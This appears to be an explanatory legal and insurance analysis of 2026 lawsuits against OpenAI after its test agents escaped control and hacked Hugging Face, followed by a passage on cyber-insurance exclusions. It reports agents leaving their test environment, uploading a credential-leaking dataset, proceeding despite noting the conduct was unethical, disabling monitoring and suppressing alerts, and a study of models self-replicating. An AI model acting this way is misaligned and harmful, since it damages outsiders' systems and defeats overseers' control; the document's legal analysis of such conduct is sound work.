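An agent can also spread like a worm, by copying its model to another computer and starting it there. In May 2026 Euronews (2026) reported on what researchers called the first known demonstration of this, by the American laboratory Palisade Research. The Decoder reported that the success rate on test computers with deliberate weaknesses rose from 6% to 81% in a year. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 achieved the top result, but Palisade Research's *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* specifies that it copied Qwen, an open model that anyone can download, rather than itself. Versions of Qwen succeeded in at most 33% of their own attempts.

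The lower figure matters more for a chain of copies, because each copy in that test would be a Qwen model. A chain grows only if each copy makes more than one new copy on average, which takes 17 attempts per copy at a 6% success rate and four at 33%. Real computers may be much harder to enter than Palisade's. Experts who spoke to Live Science were more worried about criminals using agents to automate known hacking techniques than about AI getting out of control on its own (Live Science's *AI self-replication hacks 'no longer purely theoretical,' study finds*).

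OpenAI's technical report describes no agent copying itself in this sense during the Hugging Face incident. The agents put small control programs on Hugging Face's servers, but these only ran commands and returned the results. If an agent had copied its model to someone else's computer, OpenAI could not have stopped that copy by shutting down its own machines.

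## The lawsuits over OpenAI's agents

Hugging Face had the most obvious claim against OpenAI over the July 2026 intrusion, but it has apparently not sued, though two other parties have. Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology (LASST), a nonprofit legal group in New York, sued in San Francisco Superior Court on September 29, 2026. Constantin's *OpenAI is sued over the rogue agents that hacked Hugging Face* (2026) notes that CNBC thought it was the first public case of its kind against an AI developer. California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued in the same court on November 16.

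Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofit Sues OpenAI Over Agents' Hugging Face Breach* (2026) and Stanciuc (2026), in *California sues OpenAI over the rogue AI agents that hacked Hugging Face*, describe these claims and remedies:

| | LASST | California |
|---|---|---|
| Claims | Unlawful and unfair business practices | Public nuisance, and unfair competition that includes misleading the public |
| Remedy sought | An injunction and attorneys' fees | An injunction, an order to end the nuisance, profits from the conduct, and $2,500 per violation |
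| OpenAI's response | The suit is "completely without merit" | The suit "appears to single out OpenAI" |

No ruling in either case appears to be public. A defendant in California normally has 30 days after receiving a complaint to respond. Companies often respond with a demurrer, arguing that the plaintiff would lose even if every alleged fact were true.

### A hacking claim from a group that nobody hacked

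LASST mainly argues that OpenAI broke California's Comprehensive Computer Data Access and Fraud Act (Penal Code section 502), which makes it a crime to access a computer knowingly and without permission, or to cause such access. LASST also alleges that OpenAI took data from Hugging Face and introduced a "computer contaminant" into its systems. The act's definition of a contaminant includes viruses and worms, but it also covers other instructions designed to record or transmit information without the owner's permission. Although it did not copy itself, the malicious dataset that OpenAI's agents uploaded fits this definition fairly well because it made Hugging Face's servers disclose credentials.

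Only the owner or lessee of the computer or data can sue under section 502. LASST is neither, so it sued under the state's Unfair Competition Law, which lets a plaintiff treat a violation of almost any other law as an unlawful business practice. A private plaintiff under that law can win an injunction or get back money the defendant took from it, but cannot win damages, which LASST did not seek. LASST can rely on a criminal statute but only has to meet the civil standard of proof, by showing that its account is more likely true than not.

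According to *OpenAI hit with landmark lawsuit following Hugging Face hack* (Lotz, 2026), LASST also argues that OpenAI's practices were unfair because the company disabled its agents' cyber safeguards and gave them tasks they could not solve as intended. The group accused OpenAI of "externalizing the harms of its unsafe decision-making" and pointed to a letter in which OpenAI and other technology leaders had urged organizations to prioritize cyber defense.

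### Did OpenAI know?

LASST's claim can succeed even though OpenAI did not want its agents to leave the test, because "knowingly" in California's Penal Code means being aware of the relevant facts. A driver who speeds through a puddle beside a crowded bus stop knows he will soak people, even if he doesn't want to. LASST has to show that OpenAI knew in this sense that its agents were getting into other people's computers.

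According to Lotz, LASST alleges that the agents themselves acted "knowingly". The agents' notes support this. LASST cites METR's report that some agents' reasoning showed they knew their conduct was "out of scope and unethical". Another agent called the plan "clearly infrastructure hacking". But the rule that a company is treated as knowing what its employees learn at work applies to people, so a judge would have to extend it to software and accept a model's written reasoning as proof of knowledge.

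LASST also alleges that OpenAI's employees or officers caused the access "either with actual knowledge or in willful blindness". This claim needs no new legal doctrine, but there is less evidence for it. Staff had noticed some of the earlier escapes before they restarted the tests on July 7, but nothing published so far shows that any employee knew about the break-in at Hugging Face while it was happening.

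An agent that reaches the internet without OpenAI's permission may not have entered anyone else's computer. The most useful evidence for LASST would be a message showing that OpenAI staff knew in May or June that agents were using strangers' Hugging Face accounts. If staff knew that and let the tests continue, OpenAI could hardly deny that it knew what its agents were doing to outsiders.

In *Facebook v. Power Ventures* (2016), a federal appeals court applied section 502 to a company that had kept collecting data through Facebook users' accounts after Facebook sent it a letter telling it to stop. The letter made it easy to prove what the company knew. Hugging Face could not have sent OpenAI such a letter during the attack, because it did not know whose agents were attacking it.

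Willful blindness is also hard to prove. The US Supreme Court held in *Global-Tech v. SEB* (2011), a patent case about deep fryers, that a company is willfully blind if it believes a fact is very probably true and deliberately avoids confirming it. The defendant had copied a competitor's fryer, then asked a lawyer to check for patents without telling him about the copying. OpenAI's decision to restart the tests looks more like recklessness, unless somebody avoided checking on the agents for fear of what they would find. A California judge doesn't have to adopt the federal definition, but a much looser one would make "knowingly" mean little more than "carelessly".

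Law360's *OpenAI Knew AI Was Rogue Before Hugging Face, Suit Says* quotes LASST as saying that OpenAI "straightforwardly violated California law". That statement is too confident, given how much depends on what OpenAI's staff knew. The unfair practices claim may be easier to win because it does not require proof of a mental state. Courts have not settled on one test of unfairness, but some weigh the harm a practice does against its usefulness. Under that test, OpenAI's failure to watch its agents would be harder to justify than its removal of their safeguards.

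A knowledge requirement also weakens LASST's proposed injunction, which would forbid OpenAI from "knowingly accessing or causing to be accessed" other people's computers without authorization, either itself or through its agents. If OpenAI did not know about the July attack, its conduct would not have violated such an order. LASST's founder, Tyler Whitmer, told Lotz that an injunction would push OpenAI and its competitors to change how they develop AI. An order to monitor every test and stop any in which an agent escapes would do more to achieve this, but judges are reluctant to design a company's procedures.

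### Does diverted staff time count as a loss?

Since 2004, a private plaintiff under the Unfair Competition Law has had to show that it lost money or property because of the practice it complains about. LASST alleges that its staff spent dozens of hours explaining the incident to officials, advocacy groups and the public, and giving three briefings, when they would otherwise have worked on other projects.

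The California Supreme Court accepted a similar argument in *California Medical Association v. Aetna* (2023). A doctors' association had spent 200 to 250 staff hours responding to an insurer's policy on referrals outside its network. The court held that an organization can sue if it spends resources responding to a practice that threatens its existing mission, as long as that spending is separate from the cost of the lawsuit.

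LASST spent fewer hours, but that should not matter much, since California courts accept small losses. Its bigger problem is that it is a legal advocacy group, so OpenAI can argue that briefing people about the incident was preparation for suing over it, or was simply LASST's normal work. The dates and contents of the briefings will matter. If LASST gave them before it planned to sue, and dropped other projects to do so, it has a good case for standing.

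A federal court would probably be less receptive. In 2024 the US Supreme Court held, in a case about the abortion drug mifepristone, that an organization cannot gain standing just by spending money to oppose the defendant's actions. That decision interprets the federal constitution and does not bind California's courts. The federal rule sensibly prevents advocacy groups from suing over anything they choose to campaign against. But applying it here would leave only Hugging Face and public officials able to challenge the intrusion.

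### The law against blaming the AI

LASST also relies on section 1714.46 of California's Civil Code, which was passed as AB 316 and took effect on January 1, 2026. Under that section, a defendant who "developed, modified, or used" an AI system that allegedly harmed the plaintiff may not argue that the AI "autonomously caused the harm". OpenAI built and ran the agents, so the section applies to it on either ground.

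The section removes a defense but does not create a new kind of liability. The plaintiff still has to prove every element of the claim. If a statute requires knowledge, LASST must show that someone whose knowledge legally counts had that knowledge, and OpenAI can deny this without blaming the agents. A plaintiff suing for negligence must still prove that the defendant was careless.

Defendants can also still raise other defenses and present evidence about causation, foreseeability and the fault of others. In a suit over the Hugging Face intrusion, OpenAI could use each of these:

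- On causation, it could argue that some of Hugging Face's costs came from security weaknesses it would have had to fix anyway.
- On foreseeability, it could argue that its earlier escapes gave no warning of an attack on another company's servers.
- On shared fault, it could point to the Hugging Face users who had accidentally published their access keys, or to Hugging Face's own security.

OpenAI cannot defend itself by arguing that the agents acted by themselves, but it can argue that nobody could have foreseen what they would do. The same evidence supports both arguments. A sensible judge would let OpenAI present evidence of how surprising the agents' behavior was, but would not treat an agent's decision as a superseding cause that ends the company's responsibility. This would settle whether the superseding-cause defense can apply to an agent's decision, which is an awkward question because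 California's jury instruction describes the defense in terms of what another person did.

Shared fault matters only when a plaintiff seeks damages. If Hugging Face sued over a $10 million loss and a jury found the company 20% at fault, it would recover $8 million. A court deciding whether to order OpenAI to change its tests has no award to reduce, so this defense would give OpenAI little help in either of the current cases.

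This section of the law probably changes less than its supporters hope. Nobody would have accepted the defense that the Morris worm caused the overload by itself, and the owner of a runaway machine could never escape liability by blaming the machine. But agents choose their own steps, so without this law a company could have made that argument more plausibly than any worm's author.

### California's case

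Standing is not an obstacle for Bonta, because the attorney general can enforce the Unfair Competition Law without having lost anything and can ask a court to end a public nuisance on behalf of the public. He also does not need to prove that OpenAI knew about any particular intrusion. Bot Mutiny's *California Sues OpenAI Over Hugging Face Attack* (2026), citing the BBC, quotes a statement in which he accused OpenAI of having "knowingly tested a dangerous product without proper oversight or safety procedures".

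It is much easier to prove that OpenAI knew its models were dangerous than that it knew they were inside Hugging Face. The California Attorney General points out that the company has warned about AI-powered cyberattacks for nearly a decade.

Besides the Hugging Face incident, Bonta's complaint describes incidents at the software repository RubyGems, a German website called DseWiki and the Wikimedia Foundation, according to Stanciuc. It also alleges that agents took data from Australian government websites. OpenAI has warned dozens of other organizations that its agents entered their systems. The state alleges that in some of these cases agents accessed employees' names, birth dates and addresses.

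These details are more useful than the complaint's best-known figure, which is that OpenAI allegedly admitted losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. Bot Mutiny notes that the Guardian's report on the case does not explain what the incidents were. An agent that reached an internal OpenAI service it was not supposed to use might count as a loss of control without affecting any outsider. For nuisance, the important number is how many people outside OpenAI the agents harmed or endangered.

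California subpoenaed OpenAI in September, and Bonta alleges that the company replied with blog posts, other public information and redacted copies of a few dozen external messages. *California sues OpenAI over AI agents' summer hacking spree* (Johnson, 2026) describes this as an accusation that OpenAI obstructed the investigation. If the lawsuit reaches discovery, the state will have another way to get the records.

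OpenAI's fullest reply appears in an Associated Press article by Boone (2026), *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*. Spokesperson Drew Pusateri said the suit seemed to single out OpenAI for a challenge that every major AI lab had identified. He added that OpenAI had published technical and independent reports, strengthened its safeguards and engaged constructively with Bonta's office.

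The complaint about being singled out has some basis, since Anthropic, Google and Meta have disclosed intrusions too. According to Johnson, METR and similar groups have also told Congress that many leading developers rely mainly on other AI systems to monitor models under test. But an industry's common practice can be careless. In the *T.J. Hooper* case (1932), two tugboats lost their barges in a storm their crews would have heard about on a working radio. Few tugs carried reliable radios at the time, but the court held the owner responsible because an entire industry may be too slow to adopt a necessary precaution.

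### Is unsafe testing a public nuisance?

California's broad definition of a nuisance includes anything that harms health or interferes with the comfortable enjoyment of life or property. A public nuisance must affect a whole community or a considerable number of people at the same time, and the interference must be substantial and unreasonable.

A series of intrusions fits this definition badly. OpenAI's agents entered different organizations' computers at different times, and each organization has a private right to keep intruders out. A burglar who breaks into 80 houses over several months commits 80 burglaries, but he does not block a road or pollute a river that everyone uses.

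Bonta argues that the testing itself is the nuisance because it endangers every computer connected to the internet, and that the public should not have to "bear the cost of protecting themselves" from it. Nineteenth-century American courts similarly treated a large store of gunpowder in a town as a public nuisance even before it exploded, because it endangered everyone nearby. If OpenAI's tests put a large part of the internet at risk at the same time, the people at risk could count as the community that public nuisance law requires.

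California's lead-paint litigation helps the state's case. In *People v. ConAgra* (2017), an appeals court held three companies liable for a public nuisance because they or their predecessors had promoted lead paint for use inside homes while knowing it was hazardous. The companies later settled for $305 million. The harm occurred in many separate private houses, much as the intrusions occurred in separate private networks. OpenAI is also more directly connected to the harm than the paint makers were, since it ran the agents itself, while they sold a product that others put on walls.

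Other courts have rejected nuisance claims over opioids. In 2021 a judge in Orange County ruled for four opioid makers because the local governments had not proved that misleading marketing led to improper prescriptions. That same year, Oklahoma's highest court overturned a $465 million judgment against Johnson & Johnson, reasoning that nuisance law was not meant to regulate the sale of lawful products. OpenAI can similarly argue that the legislature should set rules for testing AI.

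OpenAI can also ask where the state's public nuisance theory would stop. CrowdStrike's faulty update affected more than 8.5 million computers at once, far more than OpenAI's agents are known to have entered. If careless software testing is a public nuisance, CrowdStrike's testing was a better example. Airline passengers' nuisance claim against CrowdStrike failed because of a law about airlines, which left open whether such testing can be a nuisance. The state's best reply is that CrowdStrike made one mistake, while OpenAI allegedly kept running tests after its agents had repeatedly escaped.

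Finally, a court cannot order a company to end a danger that no longer exists. OpenAI will argue that its new monitoring and safeguards have fixed the problem. Bonta has some recent evidence against this. According to Boone, he cites OpenAI's disclosure in October that agents it used internally could disable monitoring and suppress its alerts, and a later OpenAI report that more capable models were harder to supervise.

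### What OpenAI told the public

The deception claim fits existing law more easily than the nuisance claim does. Bonta alleges that OpenAI assured the public it tested its models under strict control and constant oversight, in environments strong enough to contain them. The state has to show that such statements were likely to mislead people, but not that anyone relied on them or lost money. OpenAI's own report on the May and June escapes supplies much of the evidence that the controls were weak.

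The exact wording and date of each statement will matter. A claim that staff watch every test can be checked, but a promise to "take safety seriously" is too vague to be false. OpenAI could also point to its years of warnings about AI cyberattacks as evidence that it didn't hide the danger. But the state could use the same warnings to argue that the harm was foreseeable.

The penalty would depend on how the court counts violations. Eighty losses of control at $2,500 each would come to $200,000, which is trivial for a company of OpenAI's size. Treating each of the roughly 17,600 actions that Hugging Face recovered as a violation would raise this to $44 million, though that seems an unnatural way to count.

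Courts have counted violations involving misleading statements by the number of individual communications with the public. California won about $302 million from Johnson & Johnson on appeal in 2022 over its marketing of pelvic mesh, mostly because the company sent out so many misleading materials. The deception claim could therefore cost OpenAI much more than the intrusions would.

None of this money would go to Hugging Face as compensation. The profits OpenAI could be ordered to hand over would also be hard to calculate, because a safety test earns no revenue directly. The state would have to show how much OpenAI gained by releasing products sooner or spending less on supervision.

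### Why Hugging Face has not sued

Whitmer told WIRED that LASST acted because Hugging Face, "the obvious potential plaintiff", was doing nothing, and attributed that inaction to "structural reasons". Hugging Face has not publicly explained its decision.

Hugging Face could have several ordinary reasons not to sue OpenAI, though these are guesses. OpenAI is a customer, and Hugging Face depends on AI developers choosing to publish on its site. Hugging Face's losses also seem to have been mainly clean-up costs, which might not justify years of litigation. A lawsuit would let OpenAI demand records of Hugging Face's security weaknesses. The companies may also have settled privately.

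Hugging Face would be a much better plaintiff than LASST. It owns the computers, so it could sue directly under section 502 and recover its losses, including the cost of checking what the agents had changed. It would still have to prove that OpenAI acted knowingly. A negligence claim would not require this, but OpenAI would then argue that the economic loss rule bars recovery of clean-up costs.

A contract claim might avoid both problems. Customers of online services usually agree not to access the provider's systems without authorization. If OpenAI accepted such a term and its agents' conduct counts as OpenAI's own, Hugging Face could sue for breach without proving knowledge or carelessness. The contract was the defendant's best protection in the Nuance cases, but it could favor the victim, Hugging Face, in this one because service providers normally write their terms to limit their own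 liability, not the customer's.

Hugging Face could also wait until 2029 to decide whether to sue, and use any evidence that emerges from the state's case. Section 502 gives the owner of a computer three years to file a claim, starting from the intrusion or the discovery of the damage, whichever is later.

### Could prosecutors charge an AI company?

No AI company is publicly known to face criminal charges over these intrusions. Tucker (2026), in *Autonomous AI hacks Raise Thorny Questions of Legal Accountability*, reported that some legal experts think a criminal investigation would face "an extremely high burden". The agents acted autonomously, and there is no evidence that their developers designed them to hack into other companies' networks.

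The doubt arises because even the federal computer-damage offenses that do not require intent to cause damage require an intentional entry. A company can be guilty of a federal crime through its employees, but normally at least one of them must have had the required state of mind. An AI agent's intention would not count unless a court took the unprecedented step of treating the agent like an employee.

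Jack Nelson, a security executive and lawyer at the software company Ivanti, gave Tucker a reason to hold companies responsible anyway. Someone who keeps a tiger in an unlocked cage may not want it to hurt anyone, but he knows it could, so he is responsible for not locking the cage. Nelson was not sure the models were quite like tigers in unlocked cages, but he thought the comparison was a decent starting point.

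Comparing an AI agent to a dangerous animal works well for civil liability. The owner of a tiger is generally liable for the injuries it causes even if he locked the cage. In criminal law, California has a specific statute that punishes people who know an animal is dangerous and fail to keep it with ordinary care, but only if it kills or seriously injures someone. After two dogs killed Diane Whipple in a San Francisco apartment building in 2001, a jury convicted both of their keepers under that law. Legislators can therefore make it a crime to keep something dangerous carelessly. They have not done so for AI agents that break into computers, and courts should not extend a criminal statute to cover conduct it does not mention.

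A prosecutor would have a much better case with evidence that a manager knew agents were inside another company's systems and chose to let them continue. Someone who tells an agent to break into a stranger's network is even easier to prosecute, because the law has long treated a person who deliberately uses an unwitting helper to commit a crime as having committed it himself.

California prosecutors could also bring criminal charges under section 502, which requires knowledge rather than intent. But they would have to prove that knowledge beyond a reasonable doubt, with the same evidence that may be too weak even for LASST's civil case. Bonta avoids this problem by suing over nuisance and unfair competition.

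### Federal inquiries and attempts to stop development

The known federal investigation concerns consumer protection. The Federal Trade Commission has confirmed that it is investigating OpenAI, Anthropic and other AI companies over possible harm to consumers, according to Bot Mutiny, which cites September 30 reports by CBS News and ABC News. The commission can act against deceptive business practices, so it could examine safety claims like those Bonta is challenging.

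Other plaintiffs want courts to stop some AI development. Florida sued OpenAI in June 2026, before the attack on Hugging Face. On September 28 the state's attorney general, James Uthmeier, asked for a temporary injunction against developing models without independent oversight.

On November 12, four nonprofits filed suit in San Francisco against Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and two SpaceX companies. The nonprofits want a judge to freeze development of the most advanced models. Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026) lists LASST's founder among the lawyers. As of November 13, no defendant had responded and no court had ruled, according to Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofits Sue OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta to Freeze Frontier AI* (2026).

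The nonprofits rely heavily on warnings from the defendants' own executives, such as Anthropic chief executive Dario Amodei's estimate of a roughly 25% chance that AI's future goes "really, really badly". These warnings are good evidence that the companies foresaw serious harm, but weaker evidence that they are breaking the law. The nonprofits say it is unlawful to build AI systems that improve themselves or exceed human intelligence, but California has chosen to regulate advanced AI development rather than ban it.

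The nonprofits will probably have to argue that the work is unfair, and a judge would then have to weigh the danger against the benefits of a whole industry's research. LASST's case is much narrower because it concerns an intrusion that has already happened, and no court would have to decide whether OpenAI should be building such models at all.

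## How insurers rewrote their policies, first for state cyberattacks and then for AI agents

Merck won its case because the New Jersey courts read the old war exclusion as requiring military action. Insurers had begun replacing such wording shortly before the first ruling. On November 25, 2021, the Lloyd's Market Association issued four model exclusions for cyber policies. The association is a trade body for firms that do business at Lloyd's of London, a marketplace where groups of investors called syndicates sell insurance. At first, the syndicates could ignore the new clauses.

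Lloyd's then told syndicates that, from March 31, 2023, every standalone cyber policy had to exclude losses from state-backed attacks unless Lloyd's agreed otherwise. It set out this rule in Market Bulletin Y5381, dated August 16, 2022, according to Clifford Chance's *Lloyd's cyber war exclusion* (2023). A standalone policy covers only cyber risks, so the rule would not have applied to Merck's property policies. PropertyCasualty360 (2022) still described the new wording as an attempt to avoid the ambiguity in the Merck case.

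At a minimum, an insurer had to exclude losses from war and from state-backed cyberattacks that significantly impaired a state's security or its ability to function. It could still cover smaller attacks, such as a government's theft of one company's designs. The policy also had to make clear whether the exclusion applied to computers outside the impaired state, and how the parties would decide which state was responsible for an attack.

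### What the model clauses exclude

The Lloyd's Market Association revised its clauses on January 18, 2023. The revised *War and Cyber Operation Exclusion No. 4* defines a cyber operation as a state, or someone it directs or controls, using a computer to disrupt a system or to copy, alter, delete or block access to the information on it. The 2021 version, *War, Cyber War and Cyber Operation Exclusion No. 4*, also included operations on a state's behalf but did not mention copying. The revision therefore helps a company whose attackers sympathized with a government but took no orders from it, and hurts one that a government spied on.

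No. 4 excludes three kinds of loss:

1. Loss that arises directly or indirectly from a war, which means an armed conflict involving physical force.
2. Loss from a cyber operation that a state carries out as part of a war or in immediate preparation for one.
3. Loss from a cyber operation that turns a state into an "impacted state".

A state is "impacted" if the operation has a "major detrimental impact" on its security or defense, or on its functioning because an essential service breaks down. The clause lists banks, health services and utilities as examples of essential services, but does not specify how many people must lose the service or for how long.

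Only the third exclusion has an exception for bystanders, meaning computers outside the impacted state that belong to the policyholder or one of its service providers.

The other clauses are harsher. *War and Cyber Operation Exclusion No. 1* removes cover for every state cyber operation, however little harm it does. Among the original four, No. 3 had a threshold of harm but no exception for bystanders, and No. 2 differed from it by limiting how much the insurer would pay for less serious attacks. The law firm Bradley, in *Four New Cyber War Exclusions from Lloyd's Market Association* (2022), thought none was "very friendly to insureds", apart from the rule that an insurer must prove an exclusion applies.

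### Proving which state was responsible

Under the 2021 clauses, the most important evidence that a state was behind a cyberattack was whether the government of the country where the affected computer was located had blamed another state. Until it did, the insurer could rely on a reasonable inference about who was responsible, and "during this period no loss shall be paid". If the government took unreasonably long or never named anyone, the insurer had to prove a state's responsibility with other evidence.

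The United States blamed Russia for NotPetya almost eight months after the attack. Merck could have survived that long without an insurance payment, but a smaller company with its computers down might not have. The rule also gave governments an awkward choice, because naming the attacker could leave their own companies without coverage.

The 2023 version of No. 4 drops the ban on payment. The insurer and the policyholder consider whatever objectively reasonable evidence they have, which may include an official attribution, and the burden of proof stays with the insurer. An alternative set of clauses, marked "B", has no attribution provision, so the ordinary rules of evidence apply.

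This is an improvement for policyholders, but as Simmons & Simmons' *State sponsored cyber-attacks and insurance* points out, it can be difficult to confirm that a particular group of hackers has a state sponsor.

### Merck's loss under the new wording

If Merck's policies had contained the 2023 version of No. 4 when NotPetya struck, the insurers would first have had to prove that Russia directed or controlled the attack. Merck disputed this in the real case, but the American and British statements, the consultant's report and the later indictment would probably have been enough to prove it.

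The insurers would next argue that Ukraine was an impacted state. The worm hit Ukrainian ministries and banks, and government and banking could both plausibly count as vital functions. Merck could reply that the disruption was too short or limited to qualify, and the clause gives a judge little help in deciding.

Even if the insurers won on that point, they would still have to cover most of the claim, because most of Merck's computers were outside Ukraine. The United States was not an impacted state on any reasonable view, since the country kept functioning when one Pennsylvania hospital group lost some systems for a week. Judge Currier noted that more than 80% of Merck's damage occurred in the United States. At least $1.12 billion of the $1.4 billion claim would therefore remain insured, before the deductible.

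But the exception for bystanders would not help Merck if Russia released NotPetya as part of its war against Ukraine. Merck would then recover nothing, even for its American computers. The insurers could rely on the same evidence of a link to that war as in the real case. Merck could answer that an attack on businesses' accounting software is not part of a war just because the attacker is fighting one. The clause does not define "as part of a war", so more than $1 billion would depend on whether NotPetya was part of the war, a question the New Jersey courts avoided.

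The insurers might also try the first exclusion, arguing that the loss arose "indirectly" from the war because NotPetya would not have happened without it. This argument is weaker, because if the first exclusion covered every attack with some connection to a war, the second would have no purpose.

Lloyd's now sorts clauses on state-backed cyberattacks into seven types, listed in *State backed cyber attack wordings* (Turk, 2024). The table applies four of them to Merck's American losses, assuming that Russia released the worm and that it significantly impaired Ukraine.

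| Type | If NotPetya was part of a war | If it was not | Lloyd's policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1: excludes all state-backed attacks | Excluded | Excluded | Allowed |
| 2: excludes attacks in war and attacks that significantly impair a state | Excluded | Excluded | Allowed |
| 3: as Type 2, but covers computers outside the impaired state if there is no war | Excluded | Covered | Allowed |
| 4: as Type 3, but also covers attacks in war outside the warring states | Covered | Covered | Not allowed since January 2025 |

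Only the type that Lloyd's has since banned would have paid Merck in both cases. A syndicate may still cover cyberattacks in a conventional war, but the cover must be explicit, for example in a separate product.

The ban matters to bystanders in a full-scale war. When Russia invaded Ukraine in February 2022, an attack on the satellite company Viasat, which Western governments attributed to Russia, also cut the remote connection to about 5,800 wind turbines in Germany. A German operator with a Type 3 clause would probably have had no cover for its lost connection, even though Germany was not at war.

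### Policyholders' objections and the insurers' reason

Anderson Kill's *Insurance Companies Move to Expand Scope of War Exclusions* (2022) objected that Lloyd's was trying to broaden the traditional war exclusion. The objection is clearly right about No. 1, which removes cover for peacetime espionage. It is also right about the others if the Merck courts interpreted the traditional exclusion correctly.

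Other critics objected that the new terms were vague. The Australian law firm Allens warned in *Insurance in a time of cyber war* (2022) that undefined concepts would cause disputes. Simmons & Simmons asked whether the exclusion would still apply if a state quickly restored an essential service. For example, if an attack stopped card payments across a country for six hours, an insurer and a policyholder could disagree about whether the impact was major. Today's General Counsel's *Lloyd's Bulletin Y5381 Has The Market In A Tizzy* (2022) reported a fear that the requirement would lead to more disputes, although it was meant to reduce them.

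The insurance broker Marsh wanted to keep the clauses from accidentally excluding attacks unrelated to war, so it negotiated over the wording with Munich Re, one of the largest companies in cyber insurance. Like No. 4, Munich Re's *War and Cyber Operation Exclusion* (2023) makes an exception for computers outside an impacted state but none for attacks that form part of a war.

Insurers accept these difficulties because of accumulation, the risk that one event will cause losses for many policyholders at once. The effect is large even when the losses are only loosely connected. The insurer in the earlier example expects $100 million in claims a year because each of its 1,000 customers has a 1% chance of losing $10 million. If the losses are independent, the standard deviation, a measure of how far the total usually is from $100 million, is about $31 million. If a loss at one customer raises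 the chance of a loss at any other from 1% to 11%, perhaps because they all use the same software, the standard deviation rises to about $318 million.

Insurers normally reduce this kind of uncertainty by selling more policies, but that does not work when losses are connected. With ten times as many customers, the standard deviation falls from 31% of expected claims to 10% if losses are independent, but stays above 300% if they are connected. The cyber insurance market was worth nearly $15 billion in 2025, according to a Munich Re estimate in Claims Journal's *As AI Agents Go Rogue, Cyber Insurers Are Adapting Their Policies* (2026). Covering all of NotPetya's estimated $10 billion in damage would have taken about two-thirds of that amount.

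Turk concedes that other events can also cause accumulation and that many state-backed attacks do not. She singles out states because they may attack to disrupt another country, and so may design their attacks to cause widespread failures. This is a fair reason to expect some very large state attacks. But a limit on payments for any one event would also protect insurers from those attacks, without anyone having to prove who was behind them.

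### When an agent causes a loss without a hacker

AI agents also create accumulation risk, because many companies build them on the same few models. But the more immediate problem for policyholders is that an agent can cause a loss that their cyber policy does not describe.

Most cyber policies pay after a specific security event, such as an outsider breaking in or an employee stealing data. A break-in by a stranger's AI agent should qualify, because access is unauthorized whether a person or a program obtains it. OpenAI's agents, for example, entered Hugging Face's servers without permission. An insurer might object if its policy covered only attacks by a "person" or required malice, and Claims Journal reports that companies are unsure whether autonomous systems fit the usual definitions of an attacker.

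A policyholder's own agent is harder to fit into the policy. Claims Journal gives the example of a company that lets an agent into its network to repair security flaws. The agent exploits one of the flaws, moves through the network and exposes sensitive data. The insurer could say there was no intruder, because the company had given the agent its access. The company could say it had authorized only repairs. Robert Morris raised a similar distinction when he argued that he had merely exceeded his authorization. A policy that covers "unauthorized access" without mentioning access that exceeds authorization leaves room for the same argument.

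An agent can also cause a loss without any breach of security. Suppose a company lets an agent order supplies, and the agent buys 100,000 boxes when the company needed 1,000. No data has leaked and every system works. Claims Journal reports that when an agent works as designed but makes a costly decision, some insurers may treat the decision as a non-cyber event.

A policyholder has to show that its loss falls within the cover, but it may also lack good evidence. *One AI Failure, Four Policies* (Hinton, 2026) quotes Joani Green of the security consultancy S-RM as saying that ordinary computer logs "may not be enough to understand what happened". A company that does not keep its agent's prompts, responses and actions may be unable to show which of these events occurred.

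### What cyber insurers are changing

Cyber insurers are mostly adding or clarifying cover for AI, not removing it. Insurance Journal's *Markets/Coverages* (2026) describes a Beazley amendment from September 2026, and Business Quarter's *Beazley expands cyber cover for AI failures* (2026) describes two more from the following week. Coalition (2024), an American cyber insurer, had announced an AI amendment more than two years earlier. MSIG has said that insurers will have to keep reviewing their policy language.

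| Insurer | Change | What remains doubtful |
|---|---|---|
| Coalition | Counts an "AI security event", in which AI causes a failure of computer security, as a security failure | Whether a policyholder's own agent can cause one by misusing access it was given |
| Beazley, September 17 | Confirms cover for a cyberattack "AI-driven or otherwise" | The policyholder's own use of AI |
| Beazley, a week later | Covers lost income when a company has to shut down an AI system that performs badly, and some allegations that its use of AI broke regulations | Harm to strangers |
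| QBE | Confirms that its cyber policies cover a conventional cyber incident that an AI-related event leads to | A loss with no conventional incident |

The first Beazley amendment clarified existing cover. Rosanes (2026), in *What Beazley's AI cyber endorsement does and doesn't cover*, noted that it addressed attackers' AI but left questions about a client's own AI. Beazley's cover for shutdowns goes further, because it does not require an attack by an outsider. Recamara (2026), in *Beazley launches cover for AI shutdowns, regulatory penalties*, describes the shutdowns as voluntary. Covering voluntary shutdowns is sensible, since a company that could claim only after its agent had done damage would have a financial reason to leave it running.

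The insurer AXA XL and S-RM identified four AI losses that would involve different policies: payment fraud using a deepfake, a data breach, a defective output that harms a third party, and an outage at an important AI provider. Hinton notes that they did not say publicly which policy would pay for each. The list does not include a company's agent breaking into a stranger's network.

### Exclusions from general liability policies

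Insurers have been quicker to exclude AI from other kinds of policy, particularly general liability insurance. This is third-party cover that most businesses buy against claims for injuries and property damage, such as a customer's fall in a shop. In January 2026 the Insurance Services Office (ISO), whose standard forms many American insurers use, introduced three optional exclusions. PropertyCasualty360 (2025) gives their wording:

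- CG 40 47 excludes bodily injury, property damage, and "personal and advertising injury", a category that includes defamation and some invasions of privacy.
- CG 40 48 excludes only personal and advertising injury.
- CG 35 08 excludes bodily injury and property damage from a separate policy for products and completed work.

All three apply to harm "arising out of" generative AI, which they define as a system or model that is trained on data and able "to create content or responses". Their examples include text and code. An AI agent that writes commands and messages easily meets this definition.

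The definition may also include much simpler tools. In *Arising Out of AI?* (2026), Lyons describes an AI vision system that approves a whole run of defective products before anyone notices. An insurer could argue that each approval is a "response", even though the system produces no essays or pictures. If a product from that run injured someone, the manufacturer's ordinary liability policy might no longer cover the claim.

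The phrase "arising out of" broadens the exclusions further. Gallagher's *What construction companies should know* warns that CG 40 47 may apply even when AI is only one of the causes. New York's highest court took a similar view of an assault exclusion in *Mount Vernon v. Creative Housing* (1996). The victim of an assault in an apartment building had sued the building's owner for inadequate security. The owner's policy excluded claims "based on" assault, which the court read as equivalent to "arising out of". The court held that the exclusion applied, even though the owner's alleged fault was carelessness, because there would have been no claim without the assault.

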